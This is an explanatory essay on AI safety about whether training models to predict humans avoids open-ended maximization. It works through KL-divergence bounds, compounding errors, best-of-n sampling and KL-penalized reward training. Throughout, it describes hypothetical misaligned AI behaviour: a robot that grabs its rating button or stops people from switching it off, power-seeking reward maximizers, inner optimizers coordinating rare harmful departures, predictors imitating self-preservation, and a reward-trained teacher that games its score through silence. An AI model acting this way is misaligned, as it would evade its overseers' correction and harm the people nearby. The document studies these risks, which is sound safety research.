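# Whether training AI to predict humans avoids open-ended maximization or hides it inside the predictor

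## The proposal to train machines to predict people

Human imitation is a proposal for making advanced AI systems safe. Developers train a system to predict what a person would do in a given situation, and the system then does what it predicts instead of pursuing a goal as hard as it can. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote about the idea in 2015, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, included it in a research agenda in 2016. Critics in the same small circle answered that nothing can predict a human problem-solver well without solving problems itself. If they are right, the search and planning that the proposal seems to avoid would still happen inside the predictor, in a form that nobody designed and perhaps nobody understands.

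### A sandwich made two ways

*Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2016 talk that MIRI published in February 2017, describes a robot in a room full of sandwich ingredients. An observer rates how close each attempt comes to a sandwich, and training pushes the robot towards whatever earns a high rating. A weak robot trained this way gets better at making sandwiches. A sufficiently capable one could instead take the rating button from the observer and press it, which would earn more reward than any sandwich could.

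A related problem remains if the robot is rewarded for the sandwich itself and not the rating. Making one might succeed 99.9% of the time. Somebody could still switch the robot off, so a plan that also kept people from interfering might succeed 99.9999% of the time, and the robot would choose that plan. This is open-ended maximization, which means choosing whatever action scores highest on some objective, with no score counting as good enough.

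An imitating robot starts instead from recordings of a person making sandwiches. At each moment it computes which movement the person would probably make next, and makes that movement. It butters the bread because the person would do so at that point. If it imitates the person well, it also drops the knife about as often as the person does. It has no rating to take control of, and the person in the recordings never disabled a bystander to make finishing the sandwich more likely.

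### From prediction to action

From here on, "predictor" means a system trained to give high probability to what a person actually did or wrote next. It is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in the situation so far, such as a camera image or the preceding words of a text, and outputs a probability for each action or word that could follow.

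Training runs through the record of what the person did. Say the person buttered the bread, and the network had given buttering a probability of 0.2. The training program computes a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which comes to about 1.61. It works out which way to nudge each parameter so that the penalty shrinks, nudges them all slightly, and goes on to the next example. Once buttering gets a probability of 0.5, the penalty is down to 0.69. It would reach zero only if the network were certain of the right action. Over N recorded examples, training tries to make the average penalty small:

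L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is a situation, aᵢ is what the person did in it, and p_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the network with parameters θ assigns to that action. Every right answer comes from the record of what people did, so nobody has to judge how good the results were.

Imitation means using a predictor to act, by drawing an action at random from its predicted distribution and carrying it out. If the network gives 70% to buttering, 25% to reaching for the cheese and 5% to a pause, a program picks among the three with those weights. The robot makes the movement, the camera shows a new situation, and the network predicts again. A language model writes in the same way, adding each word or fragment of a word to the text before predicting the next. Generating a hundred continuations and keeping the one with the best score would use the same predictor, but it would not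 be imitation, because the output would be chosen by score instead of drawn at random from the predicted distribution.

### Search, planning and inner optimizers

The worry about predictors concerns what happens between the input and the list of probabilities, and explaining it requires a few more terms. Search means generating several candidate actions or answers, evaluating them and keeping the best. Planning is search over sequences of steps, judging each sequence by where it will probably lead. For example, a cook is searching when comparing two knives before cutting, and planning when thinking through the order of the steps and taking the butter out of the fridge an hour early because hard butter tears the bread.

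In the 2016 debate, "consequentialist reasoning" meant choosing actions or thoughts by their expected results, and did not imply any moral theory. The definition includes thoughts because a person with a hard problem also has to choose what to think about next, such as which part to work on or which approach to drop.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, used "optimization" in a looser sense in an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He applied it to any process that hits very small targets in a large space of possibilities, including natural selection, whatever the mechanism. A table listing a master cook's every movement would hit a small target without any internal search, so one cannot tell from skilled output alone how a system produced it.

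An inner optimizer is a part of a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach some goal. The usual example is evolution, where natural selection favoured whatever replicated and produced humans, who optimize for things of their own. Arbital's *Optimization daemons* uses the older term, "daemon", for an optimizer that arises when a system is under heavy optimization pressure. A later term is "mesa-optimizer". The Alignment Forum's entry on *mesa optimization* describes the concern that the process that adjusts a network's parameters may turn the network into an optimizer, typically one that pursues something other than what its developers wanted.

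### The copycat and its first readers

In *Against mimicry*, Christiano used the name "copycat" for a machine that predicts how its user would act and then acts that way itself. The post first appeared on Medium, by September 2015. The copies on the wiki Arbital, under the heading *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, date from early 2016, which can make the proposal look newer than it is.

Christiano thought the idea more sensible than it first appears, and he briefly answered some obvious objections. A person is never literally in the AI's situation, but one can imagine the person operating the machine by remote control, so that human and machine outputs have the same format. If a person is bad at the task, the machine could imitate a person working with the help of another AI. Predicting people may also seem a roundabout way to solve the problems that people solve, but Christiano replied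 that designers could use ordinary AI techniques to help with the prediction. For example, a planning algorithm might help predict what plan a person will follow. So the proposal did not rule out planning inside the predictor, though the planner in his example was one that designers had included deliberately.

The proposal's attraction was safety. Christiano wrote that a copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do", and that it won't devise an elaborate scheme to take over the world unless you would do so in its place. He valued this guarantee as much for its simplicity as for its strength, since anyone can understand why it rules out most catastrophes.

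Still, he came down against direct imitation, as the post's title indicates. Real machines cannot match a person exactly in any complex domain, and an inexact copy may meet the objective in a way nobody wanted, as he showed with the example of a robot that stacks blocks. He concluded that an imperfect imitator comes with no guarantee, and that falling back on maximization was sensible and the only response researchers then really understood. But he also wanted to see whether direct imitation could be fixed.

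Christiano attempted a repair in *Mimicry and meeting halfway* (19 September 2015), which describes a game with a human, Hugh, and two AI systems, Arthur and Eva. Hugh and Arthur both attempt a task. In training, Eva is rewarded for telling their outputs apart, and Arthur is rewarded for outputs that Eva mistakes for Hugh's. Hugh always completes the task, but within that constraint he tries to pass for Arthur, which steers him towards methods that Arthur can copy. Christiano claimed that no process in the scheme explicitly or implicitly optimizes for any consequence in the outside world, because all of the optimization occurs in Hugh's decisions. Critics would question the word "implicitly", because the claim holds for what Arthur's training rewards but is much less obvious for whatever computation Arthur ends up performing to pass for Hugh.

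Many safety researchers had shown little interest in mimicry because it seemed unable to exceed human level. Christiano doubted this, since the people being imitated can use AI systems themselves. But in his post on "act-based" agents, which include imitation learners, he accepted that such agents have only as much foresight as their users, and he thought this limit was part of why they are robust.

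Imitation was already common. *How common is imitation?* (Christiano 2016), on Arbital by February of that year, pointed out that object recognition systems copy human labelers, translation systems copy translators and transcription systems copy transcribers. The main exception was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Christiano expected such methods to stop working as tasks got harder, and to be replaced before they became dangerous. His examples support him only in part, because labeling a photograph takes a person a moment and the dispute is about predicting people who think for hours or weeks.

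*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, MIRI's 2016 agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, listed "robust human imitation" among eight research topics and credited Christiano with a strong influence on it. Writing a fully correct goal for a general-purpose AI by hand looked impossibly difficult to them, but "do what a trusted human would have done", given some time to think, seemed a plausible candidate for a goal that might be safe and useful to optimize. Their concrete version was a system that receives questions in ordinary language, has many of one person's past questions and answers, and must produce the sort of answer that person would give. The open problem was how to train it with some statistical guarantee that its answers would eventually be reliably good.

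Taylor and colleagues had two doubts. The first was that a careless formal version of the goal might reward harmful ways of finding out what the human would have done, such as surgery on the human's brain. The second was that imitation could be hard to scale to complex work. To imitate an engineer designing a new type of jet engine, a system might have to learn a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be significantly harder than learning to do the engineering. The objection of 2016 and 2017, that a good predictor of a problem-solver must itself solve problems, starts from a similar idea but draws a conclusion about safety rather than difficulty.

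### Why the dispute outlived its setting

In those years the proposal was largely a thought experiment. In a forum discussion of *The AI That Pretends To Be Human*, a similar scheme, participants passed over predicting the next character a person would type as "kind of crude". Developers have since built the most capable AI systems on that method. A large language model begins as a base model, a network trained only to predict text, most of it written by people. Developers of the leading models then train them further, partly by reward, so the finished models no longer purely imitate people. But any search or planning that a network learns from prediction is already present before the reward training begins.

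Researchers have not settled the matter. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) disputes six arguments, dating from 2008 to 2023, that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity with extinction.

### Three questions in one dispute

Much of the disagreement comes from running together three questions, and an answer to one of them does not settle the others.

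Mathematics can largely show what the training objective rewards. The formula above rewards the predictor for putting high probability on what the person did. It has no term for sandwiches, money or influence.

The prediction objective does not determine what computation a predictor uses, because any internal process that yields the right probabilities scores equally well. Christiano's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* discusses a clear example, a method that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004. One part of their program learns a reward function that separates an expert's behavior from the program's own attempts, and another part uses reinforcement learning to find behavior that scores well on it. Although the program maximizes reward internally, as a whole it imitates the expert. It never outperforms the expert, and it reproduces every quirk that its measurements can detect.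 Researchers have to test networks trained on plain prediction and examine their internals to find out whether they also come to contain search.

Search inside a predictor might serve the goal of the person it predicts, a slightly wrong version of that goal, or something else. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), David Krueger imagined a person who plans only a limited number of steps ahead, and a network that learns the planning but not the limit. Yudkowsky had raised a related complaint against Christiano's optimism. He argued that a predictor of humans might generalize that people take whatever action maximizes expected utility, fill in a slightly wrong account of what they value, and go on to do something irreversible, such as killing its users. Christiano, who reported the complaint in a comment on his own post, was unconvinced. He thought "The human will choose to die"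 was an absurdly bad prediction about almost anybody, and that the real issue was how hard it would be for a machine that is not human to recognize this.

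## What a prediction objective rewards and what it rules out

Suppose that at some point in the recordings the person butters the bread 70% of the time, reaches for the cheese 25% of the time and pauses 5% of the time. Even a perfect predictor receives a penalty here, because it can't determine which action will come next. Its average penalty is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.25 × 1.39 + 0.05 × 3.00, or about 0.75 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). This average is the entropy of the person's behavior, a measure of how unpredictable the person is.

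Every other predictor pays more. If h(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, and p(a) is the probability that the model gives to it, the expected penalty splits into two parts:

−Σ h(a) log p(a) = −Σ h(a) log h(a) + Σ h(a) log [h(a) / p(a)]

The left side is the expected log loss, which training tries to minimize. The right side is the entropy of the person's distribution, h, plus the KL divergence, KL(human‖model), which measures how far the model's distribution, p, is from h. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Training can change p but not h, so the loss is lowest when p equals h.

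### Why a more extreme action earns nothing

A predictor's loss rises if it exaggerates the probability of the most likely action. A network that gave buttering 99.9%, and split the rest evenly between the cheese and the pause, would have an average loss of about 2.28 nats, three times that of the perfect predictor. If the perfect predictor moved 10% of its probability to locking the kitchen door, which the person never does, its loss would rise by 0.105 nats, even if locking the door helped get the sandwich made. The recorded answers are fixed before training starts, so nothing the robot could do in the kitchen would lower the loss on them.

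For a reward maximizer, a higher score is always better, so the sandwich robot preferred the plan that also kept people from interfering. Small mistakes in the reward therefore matter a great deal. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) argues that a reward that only rarely differs from what the designers want can still lead to very bad results, in theory and in practice. The 2024 version of the paper cites two formal results in support. One, from 2021, is that the policies that earn the most reward tend to seek power, meaning the ability to achieve a randomly chosen goal. The other is that any behavior that makes the highest long-term reward nearly certain must include extensive control over threats to the machine, including people.

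Human behavior is a bounded target for training, but it can still be a harmful one, because people lie and resist being replaced. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues warn that language models trained to predict text may learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation, in ways that nobody controls. They propose a predictor that gives honest probabilities for statements instead of imitating human behavior. With plain imitation, the loss function can at best produce a model about as dangerous as the people in its training data would be with the same abilities and access.

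### Cohen and Hutter's simple argument

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind argue that this is enough to make extinction unlikely. A draft was public by 30 April 2024, and *AI Magazine* published the paper in 2025.

Cohen and Hutter first argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation on both counts, whereas an advanced imitator will probably imitate people well. They conclude that anyone who predicts otherwise should argue rigorously for every step, since all the optimization in training aims to make the imitator indistinguishable from humans. They contrast imitators with agents that plan over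 the long term, which developers train to be as competent as possible, and suggest that regulators treat the two differently.

The historical premise is true, but partly because people have lacked the opportunity. There is no record of what a person does when they could easily take control of everyone else. If an imitator were in that position, perhaps because it works faster than people or runs in thousands of copies, the records would not determine the right prediction. The argument would then have to rely on the premise about extinction, which is more convincing because many people might like to rule the world but hardly any would want it empty. So the argument gives more reason to doubt that an imitator would cause extinction than to doubt that it would take power and keep people alive.

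It also depends on the imitator imitating "well", and that can be made precise.

### How much average accuracy guarantees

Let A be an action, or a set of actions, that the person never takes in some situation, and let q be the probability that the model gives to A. Any probability spent on A has to come from the actions that the person does take. The cheapest way to free it up is to shrink all of those in proportion, by a factor of 1 − q, and this raises the loss by −ln(1 − q). Therefore

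KL(human‖model) ≥ −ln(1 − q),

and if the divergence is at most ε, then

q ≤ 1 − e^(−ε).

At ε = 0.01 the right side is 0.00995, so the model does A at most about 1% of the time. But an imitator acts many times, and divergences add up along a sequence. Over 1,000 actions at 0.01 nats each, the total is 10 nats, and the bound on the probability of doing A at least once rises to 1 − e^(−10), or 99.995%, which is too high to be useful. Lowering the bound for the whole sequence to 1% would require a divergence of about 0.00001 nats per action.

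Developers also cannot determine ε from the training loss alone, because the loss is the sum of the entropy and the divergence, and nobody knows the entropy of human behavior exactly. If a person's behavior has an entropy of 0.75 nats, a measured loss of 0.76 means the model's divergence is 0.01. If the entropy is 0.70, the same loss means a divergence of 0.06, six times as large.

Training controls the average divergence across situations, weighted by how often each one appears in the records. A situation that makes up one in 1,000 of them can have a divergence of 10 nats and add only 0.01 nats to the average, even though the model could do the forbidden thing nearly every time in that situation. Situations that never appear in the records don't count toward the average, so the bound holds only for situations like those in training.

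The bound also doesn't limit how harmful a model's departures from the person's behavior are, only how often they happen. Suppose two models each assign 1% probability to something the person never does. In one model, it is dropping the bread on the floor, and in the other, it is turning on the gas and leaving. If the models agree on everything else, their losses are identical, because the loss depends only on the probability each model assigned to what the person actually did.

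Taking control of humanity would require many departures from what the person would do, which supports Cohen and Hutter's case. If a model departed independently at random, with probability 1% each time, a scheme that needed a hundred departures in a row would have probability 10^(−200). But the bound does not imply that departures are independent. An imitator could copy the person perfectly in 99% of its runs and follow a different plan from beginning to end in the other 1%. Its divergence over a whole run would be 0.01 nats, so in runs of 1,000 actions it would meet the strict standard of 0.00001 per action. Someone guessing from a single run whether it came from the person or the machine would be right at best 50.5% of the time, so the model would not be "easy to tell from a person" until it was too late to matter. Whether training could produce such a model depends on what the network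 computes internally, and most of Cohen and Hutter's paper consists of replies to stories in which some inner agent coordinates the departures.

### The robot that can only fail convincingly

Christiano's main objection to copycats, in the post on Arbital, concerns a machine that can't match the person it copies, unlike the machines discussed so far, which could at least in principle. A person trains a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of attempts, taking about 3 seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs 10 seconds. It can, however, knock the pile over almost exactly as the person does.

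An attempt can end in a fast success, a slow success or a failure. The person's probabilities are 0.95, 0 and 0.05. The robot cannot achieve a fast success, so it can only divide its attempts between slow successes and failures.

KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. KL(robot‖human) averages over what the robot does, and it is infinite if the robot ever does something the person never does, such as stacking slowly. The person fails one time in twenty, so a robot that always fails has a divergence of ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, about 3.0 nats. By this measure, always failing is the best imitation of a person who nearly always succeeds.

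| What the robot does | KL(robot‖human) | KL(human‖robot) | Best guesser's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 3.0 nats | infinite | 97.5% |
| Stacks slowly 95% of the time, fails 5% | infinite | infinite | 97.5% |
| Always stacks slowly | infinite | infinite | 100% |

The last column shows how often an ideal judge would correctly say whether a single attempt came from the person or the robot, when each is equally likely. Christiano wrote that constant failure also makes the robot hardest to tell from the person. That is right, but a robot that usually stacks the blocks slowly is equally hard to tell from the person, provided it fails at least as often as the person does. A useful robot and a useless one can therefore get the same score.

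Switching to KL(human‖robot), the direction that prediction training uses, does not solve the problem. The person often succeeds quickly and the robot never does, so this divergence is infinite for every policy the robot could choose and cannot rank them. Suppose we make it finite by pretending that the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of a fast success. The penalty for the person's fast successes is then very large but the same for every policy, so the policies differ only in how well they match the person's failures. Any probability the robot puts on slow stacking makes that match worse, so constant failure again scores best, by 0.15 nats over the robot that fails 5% of the time.

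The designers want the robot to stack the blocks slowly, which the person never does. Christiano pointed out that designers would not even want the copycat's guarantee in a case like this.

A text predictor can produce any character that a person can, but it may still be unable to work out what the person worked out. Suppose the records are full of people who multiplied 123 by 456 on a calculator and wrote 56,088. A network that cannot do the multiplication will spread its probability over numbers of about the right size, because the people always wrote a number. It could answer "I don't know", but it gets no credit for that because nobody wrote it there. A system that imitates people by drawing from this prediction will therefore state a wrong number with confidence.

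### Errors that compound over long tasks

When a robot acts on its predictions, each mistake changes what it sees next. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp, which can lead to camera images unlike any in the demonstrations. The network wasn't trained on how the human demonstrator would recover, so another mistake becomes more likely.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows how an imitator's errors can compound. Suppose an imitator errs with probability ε at each step of a T-step task, measured along the path the person takes. If an error spoils every remaining step, the expected number of spoiled steps is roughly εT²/2. For a task of 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in 10,000, that is about 50 steps, compared with 0.1 if each error spoiled only its own step. The paper proposes training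 over several rounds, gradually passing control from the expert to the learner, and reports improved results in a racing game and a Mario game.

For more than a decade researchers took quadratic growth to be the price of learning from recordings alone. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, revised that view. Ross and Bagnell had taken the error per step as given, and for a given error the quadratic growth is real. Foster and colleagues asked instead how small the error becomes when a network trains on n complete runs with the log loss. They noticed that minimizing the log loss step by step is the same as finding the likeliest distribution over whole runs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between the imitator's runs and the expert's then satisfies

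D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n,

where |Π| is the number of different policies that the network could represent, and D is the Hellinger distance, which is similar in purpose to KL divergence but never infinite. The length of the task does not appear. The proof for an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation uses a neat symmetry. Until the imitator and the expert first disagree, they have been in the same situations, so the probability that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is in control. An imitator that rarely disagrees anywhere along the expert's path therefore cannot be wandering off on its own.

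In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the gap between imitator and expert did not grow with the length of the task once rewards were scaled to allow for length. The theory does leave some growth. If every step earns its own reward, the imitator's loss compared with a predictable expert grows in proportion to the task's length, and the number of recorded runs needed to imitate an unpredictable expert, such as a person, can grow with the square of the length. That number grows only in proportion to length if a single bad action never reduces the total reward by much.

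The result applies directly to safety because a "reward" can be any score. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) restates it for scores between 0 and 1, where the imitator's average score falls short of the expert's by at most D. If a run scores 0 when it ends in catastrophe and 1 otherwise, the imitator's risk of catastrophe exceeds the expert's by at most D. This guarantee is much better than the one from a fixed error per action, but it is hard to use in practice. A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each can represent so many policies that log |Π| may be about 11 billion, and this simple version of the bound rules out nothing until the number of recorded runs exceeds that. Subtler ways of counting policies give smaller numbers, but a guarantee about a rare catastrophe still requires a lot of data.

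The theorem also assumes that some setting of the network's parameters matches the expert exactly, and the block-stacking robot shows what can happen when none does. Rohatgi and colleagues showed more generally that if the network can come close to the expert but never match it, log-loss training may miss the closest version, and the squared distance can grow in proportion to the length of the task. If the network can assign zero probability to something the expert does, the result can be arbitrarily bad even when a good model is available. A different training method would avoid this growth but is computationally impractical. No method that adds up a penalty for each token, the fragment of text a language model predicts at each step, can do better than growth in proportion to length.

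Robots have a further problem, because a steering angle can be wrong by any amount. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that an imitator's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert is simple and the physical system settles by itself after a disturbance. No method that learns only from recordings avoids this if the imitator is a smooth, deterministic function of the current state. In a simulation designed to be difficult, random control signals eventually did better than every policy the researchers had trained. More varied demonstrations help, and so do imitators that commit to several actions at a time. When an imitator chooses from a fixed set of actions, as a language model does when it picks the next word, the error grows at most polynomially.

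All these results measure success by closeness to the expert's recorded behavior, including mistakes. Designers may want the expert's behavior without the mistakes, which is hard to learn by predicting recordings. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models an expert whose intended action is replaced by noise with some probability at every step. The number of recordings needed to match the error-free expert grows exponentially with the length of the task. Over 1,000 steps, an error rate of 1% multiplies that number by more than 20,000, and a rate of 5% by about 10^22. This exponential growth disappears if the learner can act for itself and ask the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, even if the expert still makes mistakes when answering. Some proposals for safe imitation also let the learner ask for help.

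Language models have shown compounding errors in practice. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that the more errors researchers planted in a model's record of its own earlier answers, the less accurate the model was at the hundredth turn. This happened in larger models too. It may be less of a malfunction than it looks, because somebody who has made twenty mistakes in a row will probably make another, and a good predictor that reads such a record should expect one.

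## How maximization returns when a predictor is used or trained further

A predictor that only imitates people makes their mistakes about as often as they do, and developers seldom want that. So they change how a program picks among the predictor's outputs, or they train the predictor further, and both bring back some of the maximization that imitation left out. Even without these changes, a predictor may start to steer people if its score depends on events that its forecasts influence.

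### Sharpening the distribution

Most software that runs language models has a setting called temperature, which alters the predicted probabilities before the program draws from them. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p_T(a) = p(a)^(1/T) / Σ p(b)^(1/T)

At temperature T = 1 the probabilities don't change, and the program imitates people. Suppose a predictor gives a good chess move a probability of 0.4 and two bad ones 0.3 each. At T = 0.5 the program squares these numbers to get 0.16, 0.09 and 0.09, so it plays the good move 0.16/0.34, or 47%, of the time. At T = 0.1 it plays the good move 90% of the time, and at T = 0 it always plays the most likely move. This is maximization, but of the probability that a person would make the move.

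Choosing the likeliest move improves play if weak players scatter their errors over many bad moves, because it removes those errors. But if most of them fall for the same trap, the program will make that mistake every time.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on chess. They trained three small language models, each with 50 million parameters, on the written moves of games from the website Lichess, without giving them a board or the rules. The models' training games came from players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500 respectively. Each model then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, set to three different strengths, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with limits of 1,000 and 1,300 both played at a rating of about 1,500, higher than any player in their training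 data. They did not outperform those players at a temperature of 1, and the model with the limit of 1,500 never outperformed the players in its data.

Part of this follows from a short proof. A program that samples from a perfect predictor of an equal mixture of experts, without changing its probabilities, gets the average of the experts' scores, which can't exceed the best expert's score. A low temperature replaces the average with something like a majority vote. The researchers suspected that voting failed for the strongest group because better players' moves vary less, leaving fewer scattered mistakes to cancel out. Their measurements of variety in the three sets of games fit that explanation. Low temperature raised the weakest model's estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by much more in a few positions.

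Zhang and colleagues stress that this only removes errors, and that they have no evidence of a model finding solutions beyond a human expert. Sharpening can't pick out an action that few people would take, because it makes rare actions rarer. In a choice between two actions, one with a probability of 1% falls to 0.01% at T = 0.5. Still, the result is no longer a close imitation of a person, even though each move is ordinary. Games in the experiment lasted about 38 moves. If the likeliest move always had a probability of 0.4, a person would choose it every time in less than one in a trillion games of that length.

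### Keeping the best of many samples

Another program can make rare actions common by drawing n outputs from the predictor, scoring them and keeping the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n sampling. This search happens outside the predictor, where it is visible.

Suppose a person takes some action once in 1,000 tries. If a machine draws 1,000 independent samples from a perfect predictor of that person, the action will appear at least once with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If the machine always takes the sample its scorer rates highest, and the scorer rates this action above all others, the machine will take it in about 63% of its decisions.

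Researchers often measure how far such selection moves a system from its predictor with the formula

KL(best-of-n‖predictor) = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound. If the predictor is a fair coin and the scorer prefers heads, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many times the program flips. In the example of the rare action, it is 3.7 nats if the scorer rates all the other actions equally. A shift that sounds modest in nats has therefore made the action more than 600 times as common.

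Unlike plain maximization, best-of-n sampling can't multiply the probability of any output by more than n, because the output has to appear among the n samples before the scorer can select it. With 1,000 samples, an output with a one-in-a-billion probability under the predictor has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being selected.

That limit is reassuring only if the predictor gives very dangerous actions a tiny probability. A predictor within 0.01 nats of the person can still give nearly 1% probability to an action the person never takes, and a batch of 1,000 samples would almost certainly include that action. Plain imitation takes such actions at random, whereas selecting samples by score favors the ones that score well. Errors in the scoring therefore matter much as they do for a reward maximizer.

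Selection can also shift the output further from what the predictor would produce alone when a program applies it repeatedly. Choosing the best of 10 samples at each of 100 steps takes 1,000 samples but allows a total shift of up to 100 × (ln 10 − 0.9), or about 140 nats. If the scorer judges each step by where it will probably lead, the program is planning and using the predictor only to generate candidate steps.

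*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) examined how harder selection affects the quality of a language model's outputs. Its experiments used one scorer to select the outputs and a second, "gold" scorer to stand in for what people really wanted.

As selection by the ordinary scorer became stronger, the gold score rose and then fell. Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern, but at a larger divergence from the original model.

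### Reward training with a penalty

Reinforcement learning changes the network itself, so that high-scoring outputs become likelier without any selection afterwards. Developers often start from a predictor, p, and subtract a penalty for moving away from it. The network in training, π, then maximizes

E_π[R] − β KL(π‖p),

where R is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible result has a simple form:

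π*(y) ∝ p(y) e^(R(y)/β)

It keeps the predictor's probabilities but multiplies each one by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. If the action that a person takes once in 1,000 tries gets a reward of 1 and everything else gets 0, the action's probability rises to only 0.27% with β = 1, but to 13% with β = 0.2 and 96% with β = 0.1. An output to which the predictor gives exactly zero probability stays at zero whatever the reward.

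*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the same formula as a way of updating beliefs, with the predictor as the starting belief and the reward as evidence. On this reading, the target of training is a distribution of outputs rather than the single best one, which makes training look less like open-ended maximization. This is fair when β is fixed and rewards stay within a narrow range, but rewards can add up over a long task. If a course of action earns one extra point at each of 100 steps, its weight is multiplied by e^100 when β = 1, so a low probability under the predictor does very little to rule it out.

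A further difficulty, and the main subject of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, is that the penalty measures distance from the predictor, which only approximates the person. If the person never turns on the gas and leaves, but the predictor gives this a probability of 1%, the trained network can do it 1% of the time without any penalty, even though KL(network‖person) is then infinite.

The paper's central theorem concerns an ideal predictor that considers every possible program for the person's behavior and gives more weight to shorter ones. Some program fits all the records so far. A slightly longer program behaves identently until a certain event that has never happened, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. Both programs have made the same predictions, so the records give no reason to favor the shorter one. The longer program has less weight only because of its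 extra code, each bit of which halves its weight. The predictor must therefore give it some probability, and a reward-trained network can adopt its behavior for a one-time KL penalty that depends on the length of the extra code.

This divergence does not increase with the length of the task or with how safe the person is. More human records help only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before, and the paper proves that this protection grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The theorem's practical importance depends on the length of the code, which has to include a search procedure. A 1,000-bit code would require a divergence of about 693 nats, far more than a short conversation would allow, but an agent allowed 0.01 nats per token would reach that total after about 70,000 tokens.

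No real network is an ideal predictor of this kind, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They had Mixtral, a base model, write a conversation between a teacher and a student, and used reinforcement learning to train a separate policy for the teacher's lines. The reward was a program's rating, from 0 to 1, of how positive each of the student's replies sounded. The teacher's policy had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

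With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to stay silent. The student then gave empty replies too, which the program scored as neutral, 0.5. Because silence takes up few tokens, a conversation could hold many such replies. The policy used much of its budget on the first few silences. After those, the base model also assigned high probability to more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the same thing happened less consistently. A language model that compared transcripts rated the untrained teacher better than the 20-nat one 89% of the time and the 10-nat one 85% of the time.

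A divergence budget of 10 nats is enough to make routine a pattern that the base model would produce in one conversation out of 22,000. The researchers doubted that a human teacher would respond with repeated silence even that often. Lengthening conversations under the same total budget lowered the divergence per token, but silence remained at least as common. The researchers concluded that developers should monitor the total divergence.

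The experiment shows that a network can switch, with little penalty, to a simple pattern that people would hardly ever follow. That pattern was silence, not a plan for taking control, and silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so one step of the theoretical argument remains untested. The experiment was also small. The researchers did seven training runs and discarded one because the agent had learned too little.

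Tightening the penalty may not help much either. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model.

### What still applies to current systems

In October 2024, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* described all cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learners with a KL penalty for diverging from a purely predictive base model. In a 2025 conference paper, Beirami and colleagues listed several other ways to pursue the same penalized objective, including training a model on the outputs selected by best-of-n sampling.

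In 2026, the leading developers still described prediction followed by further training. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September, credits work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* mentions changes to the pre-training data and to the grading during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5 system card*, from July, describes pre-training on a mix of web text, other datasets and synthetic data from other models. Anthropic then trained the model further to be an assistant whose behavior fits the values in a document called Claude's constitution. These descriptions don't specify whether the companies use a KL penalty or how strong it is.

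The argument that prediction has a bounded target applies fully to the first stage of this training. But even at that stage, the target is no longer purely human. If some of the text comes from models that other developers trained with rewards, a perfect predictor of that text will reproduce whatever those rewards selected for.

Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitators are probably safe doesn't carry over to models further trained with rewards, though it may still apply to the base models they started from. A strong penalty for departing from the predictor keeps a model from making very unlikely outputs common, unless the reward for them is large. Without a penalty, the predictor is only the starting point, and nothing in the objective keeps the model close to what a person would do.

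### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The people in a set of recordings never learn what the predictor expects of them, but once people see its forecasts, they may act on them. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that predicts a borrower may default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call such predictions performative.

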